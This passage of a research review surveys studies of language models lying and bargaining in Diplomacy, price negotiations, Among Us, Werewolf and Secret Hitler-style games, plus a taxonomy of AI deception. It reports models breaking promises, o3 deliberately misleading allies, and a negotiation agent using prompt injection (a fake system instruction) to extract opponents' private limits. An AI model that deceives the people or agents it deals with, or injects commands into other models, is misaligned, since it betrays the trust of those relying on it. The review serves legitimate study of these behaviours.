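Those labels separate planned lies from changes of mind, because people applied them to their own messages. People labelled 273 of their messages to Cicero (roughly 5%) and 45 of their messages to each other (roughly 2%) as lies. Cicero's messages have no such labels. The researchers recorded its plans, which could have served the same purpose, but used them only to measure persuasion.

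### Letting any language model play

Cicero needed years of human games to learn from. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a harness that lets a general language model play with no special training. The harness describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and keeps a private diary for each model. The models exchange messages before giving orders.

Each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Games ran until 1925 at the latest. The score adds the years a model survived, the supply centres it held and, if it won, the years left to play. A model that survived to 1925 with ten centres would score 35.

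OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 39.5. The margins of error are about three points, so these scores can't reliably rank the top models. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 39.1, and Llama 4 Maverick, which doesn't reason at length, scored 39.0. The weakest model, Gemma 3 12B, scored 29.4. Strong models beat weak ones, but reasoning models did not clearly beat other strong models.

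That is only weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help, because Duffy and colleagues compared different models and did not report testing one model at several thinking budgets. Their harness also retried or substituted a default action if a reply took more than 30 seconds, which could penalise a model that thinks for longer. Prompts made a large difference too. Devstral-Small won three games in ten with the basic prompt and nine in ten with one that urged it to attack.

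Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether hidden intentions reduce a reasoning model's advantage. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, which is unlikely to be luck. With messages, it led by 0.65 points. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. But the lead with messages is so uncertain that the true leads could be the same size. Intentions are also hidden in the game without messages, since players give their orders at the same time.

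The version Duffy and colleagues published in 2026 has the same figures on promises and still covers models from 2025, so it can't show how GPT-6 Astra or other recent models would do.

### Broken promises

Duffy and colleagues also checked how often four models kept their promises, using eight games for each. GPT-4o picked out the promises that the model playing France had made, and a second copy of GPT-4o judged whether the model's next orders matched them. The table shows the share of promises broken.

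| Model | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay out of a conflict | To attack together | To support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |

The models broke between 60% and 78% of their promises to support or to join an attack. Duffy and colleagues call these broken promises betrayals, and suggest that models keep the promises that require little of them and break those that limit their freedom.

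Simple mistakes could produce a similar pattern. A model can stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, but to support an ally it has to write exactly the right order. The harness lists a model's possible orders but leaves out support for other players' units, so the model has to work out those orders itself. The harness also tells models that they won't see the full conversation when they choose their orders, so a model may lose track of a promise that isn't in its notes. In the main test, 6% to 14% of orders were invalid.

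The judge may also have counted too many agreements, because its instructions treat phrases such as "Let's" and "We should" as implicit ones. Three runs of GPT-4o agreed on 84% of a sample, but they could share the same bias.

After each round of talks, the harness collects a private summary from the model, which includes the moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out. Comparing these summaries with the orders would separate deliberate betrayals from botched orders. It would not fully separate planned lies from changes of mind, because the model writes the summary after the talks. The published rates are based only on promises and orders, so they don't reflect either distinction.

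In one Diplomacy game, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war in late 1906 unless it withdrew two armies. Italy gave in, but France invaded anyway in spring 1908. Kimi-K2 wrote in its diary that the attack "disrupts Italy's southern holdings and prepares for further expansion". The attack was clearly deliberate, but the entry doesn't show whether Kimi-K2 had already planned it when it offered peace.

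In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues told models to win over hostile players by a given method, such as reasoning, apologising or lying. Lies improved the other player's attitude in 11% of attempts, and fake administrator commands did so in 31%. The most persuasive models were DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, while GPT-4.1-mini achieved little without the fake commands. The target was always Mistral-Small, and other models may be harder to persuade. Because the models were told which method to use, the results don't measure how readily they lie.

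### The public matches

The harness grew out of public matches that the media company Every streamed in June 2025. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models, which played seven at a time and could each send up to five messages per round. The project's creator, Alex Duffy, said that o3 schemed and manipulated other models and that Claude often chose peace over victory.

Every's *Would your LLM ever lie to you?* (2025) gives examples of o3 hiding its intentions. In one game, o3 told Gemini 2.5 Pro that they were allies while secretly working to defeat it. In another, o3 led a coalition against Germany, secretly protected Germany from elimination, then won. According to Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?*, o3 won most of 15 games.

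The best evidence of a planned lie comes from o3's diary. Firstpost reports an entry in which o3 wrote that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to "exploit German collapse". This is more informative than a broken promise because it records an intention. It may still be an explanation the model made up afterwards, and an organiser picking out memorable moments will naturally find dramatic ones. These accounts don't show how often o3 lied, and o3 was not one of the four models whose promises Duffy and colleagues checked.

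The matches also don't show that reasoning makes models better at deceit. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, wrote 300-word messages and was soon out of the game, which Every attributed to "overthinking". Nobody played the same model at different thinking budgets.

King's College London's *Shall we play a game?* compares words and actions more systematically, using a nuclear crisis game. It reports that Claude almost always did what it had signalled while the stakes were low, but consistently went further than it had signalled once the conflict escalated. This happened only in scenarios without a deadline. The pattern fits a plan to build trust and then exploit it, but a model that reacted to each crisis as it came could behave the same way.

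### Working out who gains from a lie

People in Wongkamjan and colleagues' games were poor at spotting lies. In *Should I Trust You?* (2025), Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues tried to do better by calculating what each side would gain if the recipient believed a proposal. Their detector, CTRL-D, extracts the proposed moves from a message and uses Cicero's estimates of value to work out three numbers:

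- Bait is what the recipient would gain by accepting, compared with following their own plan, if the sender kept the deal.
- Switch is what the recipient would lose if they accepted and the sender then broke the deal.
- Edge is what a sender who planned to break the deal would gain from the recipient's accepting it.

Suppose Austria asks Italy for support. Italy's position would be worth 6 if both kept the deal, 5 if Italy declined and followed its own plan, and 3 if Italy helped and Austria attacked it. Austria's attack would be worth 7 with Italy's help and 5 without. The bait, Italy's gain from a kept deal over its own plan, is 1. The switch, the difference to Italy between a kept deal and a betrayal, is 3. The edge, Austria's gain from Italy's help, is 2. An honest offer can have the same numbers, so CTRL-D passes them and the wording of the message to a classifier trained on human games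 in which players had labelled their own lies.

The researchers tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages containing 80 lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. Its precision was 95%, although with so few flags the true figure could be considerably lower. It missed the other 61 lies, catching only 24% of the total. In 41 of the misses, it had found no explicit proposal to evaluate. When the researchers corrected the extracted moves by hand, it caught 30% of the lies.

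Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, caught 55% of the lies but flagged nearly half of all messages. Only 9.5% of its flags were correct, barely better than the 8% expected from flagging at random. It saw the board, the message and the orders Cicero expected from the sender, and it often treated any difference between the message and those orders as a sign of deceit. A larger model with time to reason might do much better, but the study didn't test one. It also didn't test the classifier without the three numbers, so it's unclear how much they helped.

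Because the labels came from the players themselves, this test measures how well CTRL-D detects planned lies. A second test used games from Meta's collection, which has no such labels. Reviewers compared the sender's promises with the orders that followed and judged 73% of CTRL-D's flags correct. The flags judged correct could include messages from players who meant what they said and later changed their minds.

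## Bargaining with private prices

In price bargaining, the buyer and seller each hide the worst price they would accept. Language models usually reach a deal, and stronger models tend to get better terms than weaker ones. In the most direct test of thinking budget, GPT-5.2 reached agreement sooner when it thought longer, but neither the total gain from the deal nor how the two sides split it changed measurably.

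### A buyer at 100 and a seller at 60

Suppose a buyer would pay at most 100 for a used bicycle and the seller would accept no less than 60. Both gain from a sale at any price in between. Their joint gain, or surplus, is 100 − 60 = 40, and the price only decides how they divide it. At 80, each gains 20. At 90, the seller gains 30, which is 75% of the surplus, and the buyer gains 10.

Because the limits are private, each side can profit by misstating its own. Suppose both name a limit at the same time. If the buyer's stated limit is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two. The table lists the buyer's gain first, then the seller's.

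| | Seller states 60 | Seller states 80 | Seller states 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer states 100 | 20, 20 | 10, 30 | 5, 35 |
| Buyer states 80 | 30, 10 | 20, 20 | no deal |
| Buyer states 70 | 35, 5 | no deal | no deal |

A buyer facing an honest seller does better by claiming a limit of 70 than by telling the truth. But if the seller exaggerates too, they can lose the whole 40.

Perfect reasoning wouldn't prevent this. Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed simultaneous offers with private limits in 1983, according to the literature review in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026). Suppose each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200. In the best-known equilibrium, a buyer with limit b and a seller with limit s state

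buyer: ⅔b + 16⅔

seller: ⅔s + 50.

A buyer willing to pay up to 100 offers 83⅓, and a seller willing to accept as little as 60 asks for 90, so they make no deal. Players who follow these bidding rules trade only when the joint gain is at least 50. They miss about 44% of the deals worth making, yet neither could do better on average by changing strategy alone. A model that reasons better about its own interests could therefore reduce the joint gain.

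It helps to measure the joint gain and each side's share of it separately. When the only issue is price, the joint gain depends only on whether there is a deal. When negotiators also settle a quantity or a starting date, some deals are worth more in total than others. The deal rate alone can mislead, because a buyer who will pay at most 100 and a seller who will accept no less than 110 should not make a deal. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a price-negotiation test, deliberately includes such cases.

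### Thinking longer

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models. A seller who makes a product for 30 a unit bargains with a buyer who will resell it for 60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The models take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and each round of delay shrinks a side's payoff by 10% to 60%, depending on how patient the prompt makes that side.

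When each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself, 98.9% of negotiations ended in a deal, and the models achieved 95.4% of the largest possible joint gain. The negotiations took about three rounds, compared with an average of 1.25 at equilibrium.

Liang and Xu then varied GPT-5.2's reasoning effort, with 240 negotiations per setting. All of the negotiations ended in a deal. The joint gains below are percentages of the maximum.

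| Effort | Rounds | Joint gain | Joint gain after delay costs | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.95 | 97.2% | 70.7% | 41.4% |
| Medium | 2.68 | 98.2% | 76.9% | 37.9% |
| High | 2.53 | 97.7% | 78.5% | 36.5% |

Only the number of rounds and the joint gain after delay costs changed by more than chance could explain. High effort closed about 30% of the gap between low effort and the equilibrium's 96.4%. The practical value of this improvement depends on what a round costs. Language models can finish one in seconds, and Liang and Xu treat their delay costs as a stress test.

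The flat joint gain before delay costs is weak evidence that thinking doesn't help, because at low effort the model was already within three points of the maximum. It is even weaker evidence about each side's own share, because both sides always had the same effort setting and any advantage from thinking could have cancelled out. A better test would have a high-effort copy bargain with a low-effort one. *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) also studies how reasoning affects negotiation by having models play against themselves, so it has the same limitation. Liang and Xu also didn't run a version in which the seller knows the demand, so their results can't be compared with an open version of the same negotiation.

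The models made some strategic use of private information. A buyer who expects high demand can gain by pretending to expect low demand, because the seller will then think there is less to divide. By an automated count, high-demand buyers did this in an average of 13.8% of their turns, and low-demand buyers in 1.3%. But buyers did it least when they were impatient, when they have the most reason to do it at equilibrium. Sellers who made the opening offer proposed 60.5 units on average, roughly midway between the two possible demands. At equilibrium, they would have made an offer designed to reveal which kind of buyer they faced.

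### Avoiding bad deals

Reasoning models had a much clearer advantage in turning down deals that would lose money. Every model's prompt included an instruction to reject such deals, but one side accepted a loss in 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's, neither of which is a reasoning model. The rate was 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older reasoning model, and averaged well under 1% for the six newer reasoning models. The non-reasoning models were also the oldest, so age may explain part of the difference.

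Most of the loss-making deals came from bad arithmetic. In 109 of the 138, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from sales.

The pattern was different when the calculation was simpler. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, cars and homes. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. GPT-4o-mini exceeded its budget in 0.36% of cases, the lowest rate of the nine. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 1.69%, compared with 0.53% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length. Checking a price against a budget takes one comparison, while Liang and Xu's buyers had to estimate revenue from uncertain demand. Reasoning may therefore help mainly when the calculation is hard, whether or not any information is hidden.

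Weaker models acting as buyers also often revealed their private budget when sellers asked, although their instructions said to do so only if necessary. Sellers then moved their offers towards that figure, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 never overpaid in this way. The last two don't use long reasoning, so a model can avoid this mistake without it.

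### Who gets the larger share

In the same consumer sales, o3 negotiated the best prices overall but closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. Its results resemble those of the bicycle seller who states a limit of 90 and either gets excellent terms or makes no deal. GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, made the highest total profit as a seller, 13.3 times GPT-3.5's, compared with 12 times for DeepSeek-R1.

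Weaker models got worse prices when they bargained with stronger ones. When GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1, the average price was 14% lower than when DeepSeek-R1 sold to a copy of itself. Weak buyers facing DeepSeek-R1 paid between 1% and 2% more. These figures cover only 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. The 14% is a fall in the sale price, although the paper describes it as lost earnings. The percentage loss in profit would be larger.

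Liang and Xu found a similar effect when GPT-5.2 bargained with the smaller GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 took 65% of the joint gain as seller and 52% as buyer. The joint gain was about the same as when each model faced itself. Both are reasoning models, so the difference can't be explained by one model having reasoning and the other lacking it.

Negotiating style also varied between companies' best models. Against the other two, Gemini 3 Pro took 67% of the joint gain as buyer and 48% as seller, while Qwen3-Max took only 27% as seller. The patience settings affected the split more than the choice of model did. Across these pairings, buyers took 81% of the gain when the seller was the impatient side and 46% when the buyer was.

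Liang and Xu had each model buy from a copy of itself. When the resale price was higher, GPT-4o-mini earned more as a buyer than GPT-5.2 did. They conclude that a more capable model doesn't necessarily get more for a buyer, but GPT-4o-mini's profit may only mean that GPT-4o-mini is a poor seller.

*LLM Rationalis?* compares four language models with human negotiators and reports that more capable models do not negotiate better. People adapted to the situation, while the models tended to settle on extreme positions regardless of which side had more bargaining power. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to assume that general ability carries over to bargaining.

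Language models may also agree too readily. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in games with several traders. The statistical agents made aggressive proposals that others often rejected, yet they gained the most. Language models made more conservative offers and did about as well as people overall. As in the equilibrium with simultaneous offers, a strategy that loses some deals can gain more on average.

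### Finding a better deal for both sides

Negotiations over several terms leave more room to improve the joint gain. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, adapted exercises from business-school negotiation courses. Each side has private preferences and a private fallback if the talks fail. Write s₁ and s₂ for what the two sides gain over their fallbacks. Then

joint gain: P = s₁ + s₂

side 1's own share: s₁/P.

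In a job-offer exercise, 23 pairs of MBA students averaged 87.4% of the maximum joint gain. The table gives the averages for pairs of identical models, with and without a scaffold that has the model work out what the other side wants and plan its next move.

| Model | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
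| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

The scaffold clearly helped Grok 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 had little room to improve and showed no measurable benefit. Because each model is compared with and without the scaffold, the results are fairly good evidence that extra reasoning about the other side can raise the joint gain. But the scaffold also directs what the model thinks about, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking for longer.

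To measure the share each model won for itself, the researchers had different models bargain with each other. GPT-5 clearly led when price was the only issue. The researchers analysed results with and without the scaffold separately, so the rankings can't show how much a model gains by thinking more than its opponent. GPT-5 also did at least as well as trained students in 144 completed sessions, about 92% of which ended in a deal.

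The study also estimated how often models lied. The rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in the single digits or low teens for xAI's models. xAI's Grok 4 achieved a larger joint gain than the students, so a good joint result doesn't require frequent lying.

### A competition between prompts

Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere ran a competition in February 2025 in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job, according to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. They held more than 180,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the competition compared prompts rather than models.

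The overall winner, NegoMate, reasoned in writing before each negotiation. It was prompted to analyse its goals, rank the issues, set a walk-away limit and consider what the other side might want. According to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), it reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations. It ranked in the 99th percentile for joint gain and the 93rd for the value it claimed for itself.

NegoMate is the only example here that combined added reasoning with a high score on both measures. But it is one winner among hundreds of entries. Its prompt also contained negotiation advice and protection against manipulation, and nobody tested that prompt without the reasoning.

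Agents whose prompts emphasised dominance claimed more value when they reached a deal, but created less joint gain. Warm agents reached more deals. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that one entry, "The Art of the Deal", was told to be ruthless, and other agents walked away so often that it struggled to claim much value.

The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", got around not knowing its opponents' private limits by using prompt injection, which means hiding commands in text that a model reads. It sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking the other agent to list its opening, middle and final offers and promising that the sender wouldn't see the answer. An agent can therefore claim a large share by exploiting a security weakness in its opponent, without reasoning any better about prices.

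### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods instead of invented ones. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them with a budget of $100 per person. The agents posted items and haggled on the messaging service Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, in the market whose deals people carried out.

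Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants didn't know about this difference until they had completed a survey.

People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are noticeable against a median price of $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

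The participants mostly didn't notice that they got worse prices with Haiku. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance could easily produce that split, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus.

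The price differences affect how the buyer and seller split the gain from a deal, since a dollar gained by the seller is a dollar lost by the buyer. The extra deals might mean a larger joint gain, but Opus agents may also have made deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. Anthropic compared two models that differ in many ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale.

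### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

In some games, reasoning models achieve a smaller joint gain because they favour their own payoffs. Researchers often test this with a public goods game. Suppose four players have 10 chips each and may put any number of them into a pot, which the organiser doubles and divides equally. A player gets back only half a chip for each chip they contribute. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 20 chips. If one player keeps all 10 while the others contribute everything, that player ends with 25 and the others with 15. If nobody contributes, each ends with 10.

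In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models were much more likely to free-ride, keeping their money while others paid, than non-reasoning models, which almost never did. The non-reasoning models also earned more in total and were more willing to join a group that could punish free-riders. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compares models such as GPT-4o and o1 in six games of cooperation and punishment. Groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less over repeated rounds.

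Keeping the chips is the correct choice for a selfish player who will never meet the others again, but that doesn't explain why groups of reasoning models ended up poorer in repeated games. A stronger objection is that extra thinking may not be the cause, because the two kinds of model also differ in their training.

Public goods games also differ from bargaining in that a free-rider still collects a share of what others contribute, while a negotiator who demands too much may get nothing. That may be why GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all achieved larger joint gains than students in the job-offer exercise, and why GPT-5.2 reached a deal every time at every effort level. Reasoning models can evidently cooperate when their own gain depends on the other side's agreement.

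## Werewolf and other games built on lying

In Werewolf, Among Us and similar games, some players receive a secret role and win by deceiving the rest. Language models lie readily in these games when it helps them win. Ratings based on wins suggest that reasoning helps liars more than the players trying to catch them. But when players reported whom they suspected, reasoning made those trying to catch liars slightly more accurate and gave the liars no measurable advantage.

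### How the games work

Dimitry Davidoff invented Mafia, also known as Werewolf, in 1986, according to *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026). The werewolves know each other and kill a villager each night. By day, all the players discuss who the werewolves might be and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win by eliminating every werewolf, and the werewolves win if the villagers no longer outnumber them.

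Among Us moves this to a spaceship, where crewmates do jobs in different rooms while hidden impostors kill them and pretend to work. In Avalon, a variant of The Resistance, players choose teams for missions that hidden spies try to sabotage. One player on the good side, Merlin, knows who the spies are. The good side must also keep Merlin's identity secret, because the spies can still win by working it out.

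A poker bluff is a bet and ends with the hand, but a werewolf has to lie in words and keep the story consistent for the whole game. In a game like Among Us, an impostor who claims to have been in the storage room must remember that claim at the next meeting, and anyone who was there can contradict it.

Catching a liar takes the same kind of inference as reading a bet. Suppose two of seven players are impostors, so a crewmate starts with a suspicion of one third for each of the other six. If impostors give a vague alibi 60% of the time and honest players 20%, a vague alibi raises the suspicion to

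(⅓ × 0.6) / (⅓ × 0.6 + ⅔ × 0.2) = 60%.

If impostors learn to be vague only 20% of the time, the alibi doesn't help identify them. A good liar therefore has to predict what an honest player would say in order to sound like one.

### The Secret Agenda

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether models would lie when lying clearly gave them an advantage. In their game, based on the board game Secret Hitler, three Liberals face a Fascist and a Fascist Leader, and the Leader's side wins if the group elects the Leader president within ten rounds.

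The researchers scripted the first five rounds, and every model joined in round six as the Leader. The other players had just nominated the model, and two asked directly which side it was on. The game's law forbids lying, but according to the prompt, nobody could detect a lie or would enforce the law. The model's instructions were to play ruthlessly and care only about winning.

All 38 models lied at least once. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 lied in every trial, and mid-sized models such as Llama 3.3 70B lied in 90% to 100% of trials. Grok 3 lied in only two of ten trials. All six models tested on a version with the sides renamed Snails and Slugs also lied. Interpretability tools used to find signs of deception in a model's internal activity mostly failed to detect the lies.

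"At least once" is an easy threshold to meet. A model that lied 10% of the time would have a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials. Each model had only 2 to 30 trials, too few to show whether stronger models lie more. Some of the smallest models also misunderstood their role.

Some of the lies were clearly deliberate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning included the words "since the system can't verify, you can lie", although the prompt had already made that point. But the test stopped after one speech and no other player responded, so it measured whether models were willing to lie, not whether they could fool anyone or keep up a story.

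### Does reasoning help the liar more?

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) provide the main evidence that reasoning gains carry over to games built on lying. They ran 2,054 games of *Among Us* among 18 models, with five crewmates and two impostors in each game. The models received the rules but no examples of how to lie. Each model got a deception rating from its results as an impostor and a detection rating from its results as a crewmate.

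Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 had much higher deception ratings than other models, but their detection ratings were about the same. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier models are improving more at deception than at detection.

The ratings may exaggerate this difference because they come from team results in games that mixed several models. A model's skill affects the result more when it is one of two impostors than when it is one of five crewmates. So even if reasoning improved both skills equally, detection ratings would probably vary less between models than deception ratings. An impostor can also win without persuading anyone, by killing out of sight or surviving until the game's 50-step limit.

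Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, measured the two skills more directly, over 8,718 games of Among Us with 21 models. Before and after each discussion, every player stated the probability that each of the others was an impostor. Write b for that probability, and let y be 1 for an impostor and 0 for a crewmate. Then

detection = 1 − average of (b − y)²

deception = crewmates' suspicion of the impostor before the discussion − their suspicion after it.

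Three models played both with and without reasoning. Each version played 60 games with copies of itself in every seat. In each cell of the table, the first figure is without reasoning and the second is with it.

| Model | Detection score | Rise in suspicion of the impostor (percentage points) | Impostor win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.845 → 0.856 | 7.8 → 12.3 | 20% → 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.809 → 0.822 | 3.7 → 5.6 | 25% → 27% |
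| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.818 → 0.851 | 3.4 → 11.6 | 25% → 17% |

All three models detected impostors slightly better with reasoning, and suspicion of the impostor rose more during discussions. The crewmates were reasoning too, so the impostors were lying to a tougher audience, and the rise in suspicion doesn't show that reasoning made them worse liars. The results suggest that detectors gain more than liars when both sides reason more. The win rates don't show this, since they rose for two models and fell for the third, by no more than five games in 60, which could easily be luck.

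The detection scores are also less impressive than Mirakhor's claim that "detection is solved" suggests. In games with two impostors, the 21 models averaged only 0.75 to 0.78. A crewmate who knew only the number of impostors and suspected everyone equally would score about the same (about 0.80 at the start of a game).

For every model, suspicion of the impostor rose on average during discussions. This does not establish Mirakhor's conclusion that impostors win without successfully deceiving anyone. Discussions let witnesses share what they saw, so suspicion of a guilty player would tend to rise whatever the player said, and a good lie might only limit the increase. The software also gave impostors a prepared alibi and a choice of three kinds of lie, and it filtered out confessions. This help may have hidden differences between models.

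Mirakhor's results show that winning is a poor measure of lying. In games between different models, a model's success as a crewmate had a correlation of 0.81 with its detection score, but success as an impostor had a correlation of only 0.22 with deception, which could be due to chance. The number of impostors had a far larger effect on how often they won. When copies of one model played each other, a single impostor facing four crewmates won 6.5% of games, while two impostors won 54%.

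### Evidence from other games

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) avoided the problem of mixed teams by having one model fill every seat on a side. It rated ten models, most of them small, on both sides of six hidden-role games. In The Resistance, GPT-5-mini had the highest rating against the spies (1296) but was average as a spy (1076). Qwen2.5-3B was much weaker against the spies (603) than as a spy (1050).

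Reasoning didn't give a clear advantage in detecting werewolves either. As villagers, GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, cast 77% of its daytime votes against werewolves, and GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, cast 76%. Random voting would have picked werewolves 43% of the time. But GPT-5-mini is probably also a smaller model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Game Arena* (2026), which also splits its Werewolf ratings by role, found GPT-5-mini weak in every role against stronger opponents.

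He and colleagues also tested reasoning done before the game. GPT-5-mini studied ten games it had played against itself and wrote a strategy guide, which one side then used. In Werewolf, the guide raised the werewolves' win rate from 37% to 67% and the villagers' from 63% to 72%. Averaged over three games, the liars gained 76 Elo points and the detectors 26, but the margins of error overlap heavily. With Qwen3-32B, the detectors gained 53 points and the liars lost 10.

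Thinking without experience of the game could make play worse. When GPT-5-mini wrote a guide from the rules alone and revised it twice, the werewolves' win rate fell to 18% and the villagers' to 40%. One tactic in the guide was to vote for someone just to see who defended them. Werewolves who used it drew attention to themselves, and the villagers usually voted against them.

Training a model to reason better seems to help the players looking for liars more than the liars themselves. *CaM-Wolf* (2026) reports that its training improved results most for the villagers. The werewolves still won more often than the villagers with every model and prompting method, and the best system identified only 32.6% of the other players' roles correctly.

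Researchers have raised win rates in Avalon by having models reconsider their first thoughts or search a tree of possible moves, according to the review in *AVCORP* (2026). Win rates alone can't show whether these methods make models better at lying, detecting lies or ordinary planning.

Newer models also differ widely in how well they lie. *QUACK* (2026) uses a game in which Geese try to find hidden Ducks. As a Duck, Claude Opus 4.7 won 13.3% of its games and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 32.2%. GPT-5.5 had the best record as a Goose, winning 81.1% of its games, even though 12.1% of its accusations had no support in anything it had seen or heard.

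None of these studies settles the question. A better test would give extra reasoning to the liars alone, then to the detectors alone, against the same opponents each time. It would need to record the players' suspicions as well as wins, and let the liars invent their own stories.

### A taxonomy of deception

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, define deception as output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs. They classify it in three ways:

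- Origin: Behavioural deception is a side effect of training, such as an invented citation. Strategic deception serves a goal. To call a case strategic, researchers need evidence that the model had a goal, represented the false belief as helping it, and chose its output for that reason.
- Object: This is what the output misrepresents. The seven options are facts about the world, the model's confidence, its reasoning, its sources, its abilities, its future commitments and its objectives.
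- Mechanism: Fabrication means stating something false. Omission means leaving out something relevant. Pragmatic distortion means saying something true in a misleading way.

The taxonomy doesn't cover whether anyone asked for the deception or whether the listener had reason to expect it. The last two columns of this table add those questions.

| Case | Place in the taxonomy | Did anyone ask for it? | Does the listener expect it? |
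|---|---|---|---|
| A player threatens an attack it knows it can't carry out | Strategic fabrication about abilities | No, but the rules allow it | Yes |
| A werewolf claims to want the werewolves caught | Strategic fabrication about objectives | Yes, the role requires it | Yes |
| An agent on a shared task hides a fact to get its way | Strategic omission about the world | No | No |

Shi and colleagues list bluffing in poker under fabrication about abilities, but it is closer to pragmatic distortion, because the player misleads through what the bet implies, without making a false statement.

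Most tests of deception focus on false statements, but models may rely more on subtler methods. All 50 tests that Shi and colleagues surveyed covered fabrication, while only nine covered omission and three covered pragmatic distortion. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of 1,100 Among Us games, found that impostors mostly gave evasive or ambiguous answers instead of lying outright, and that this rarely helped them win.

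Unprompted deception is the hardest kind to establish. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where they gathered resources and talked freely. The prompts didn't mention deception or strategy. The study classed 29% of messages as deceptive when the agents' goals were aligned, 22% when they competed, and 19% when the goals were mixed.

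That order is surprising, since agents with the same goal should have the least reason to mislead each other. Some of the messages may have been careless or incomplete, so they would count as behavioural deception at most. Researchers can look for strategic deception by changing an agent's incentives, reading its reasoning, comparing its words with its actions or examining its internal activity.

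### The objection from role-play

Playing a werewolf well requires lying. Critics can therefore argue that lies in these games show only that a model follows the rules, just as an actor playing a thief isn't stealing. The models have probably also learned from many descriptions of such games in their training data that players are supposed to lie.

*Triadic Werewolf* (2026) supports part of this objection. It found that models generally lied according to a fixed policy for each role. After the first day, for example, GPT-4.1 told no lies when it played the Doctor, a role on the villagers' side. If lying depends this much on the role, a model's rate of lying as a werewolf is weak evidence of how often it would lie to a user.

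Golechha and Garriga-Alonso accept that their game requires deception, but reply that it shows how agents might behave in other settings where deception would help them reach a goal. The games do show that models can invent a false story and defend it when questioned. Strategic deception requires that ability, but having it doesn't mean a model will use it without being asked. Failing at the game wouldn't prove that a model lacks the ability either, because it might play badly or hide its skill.

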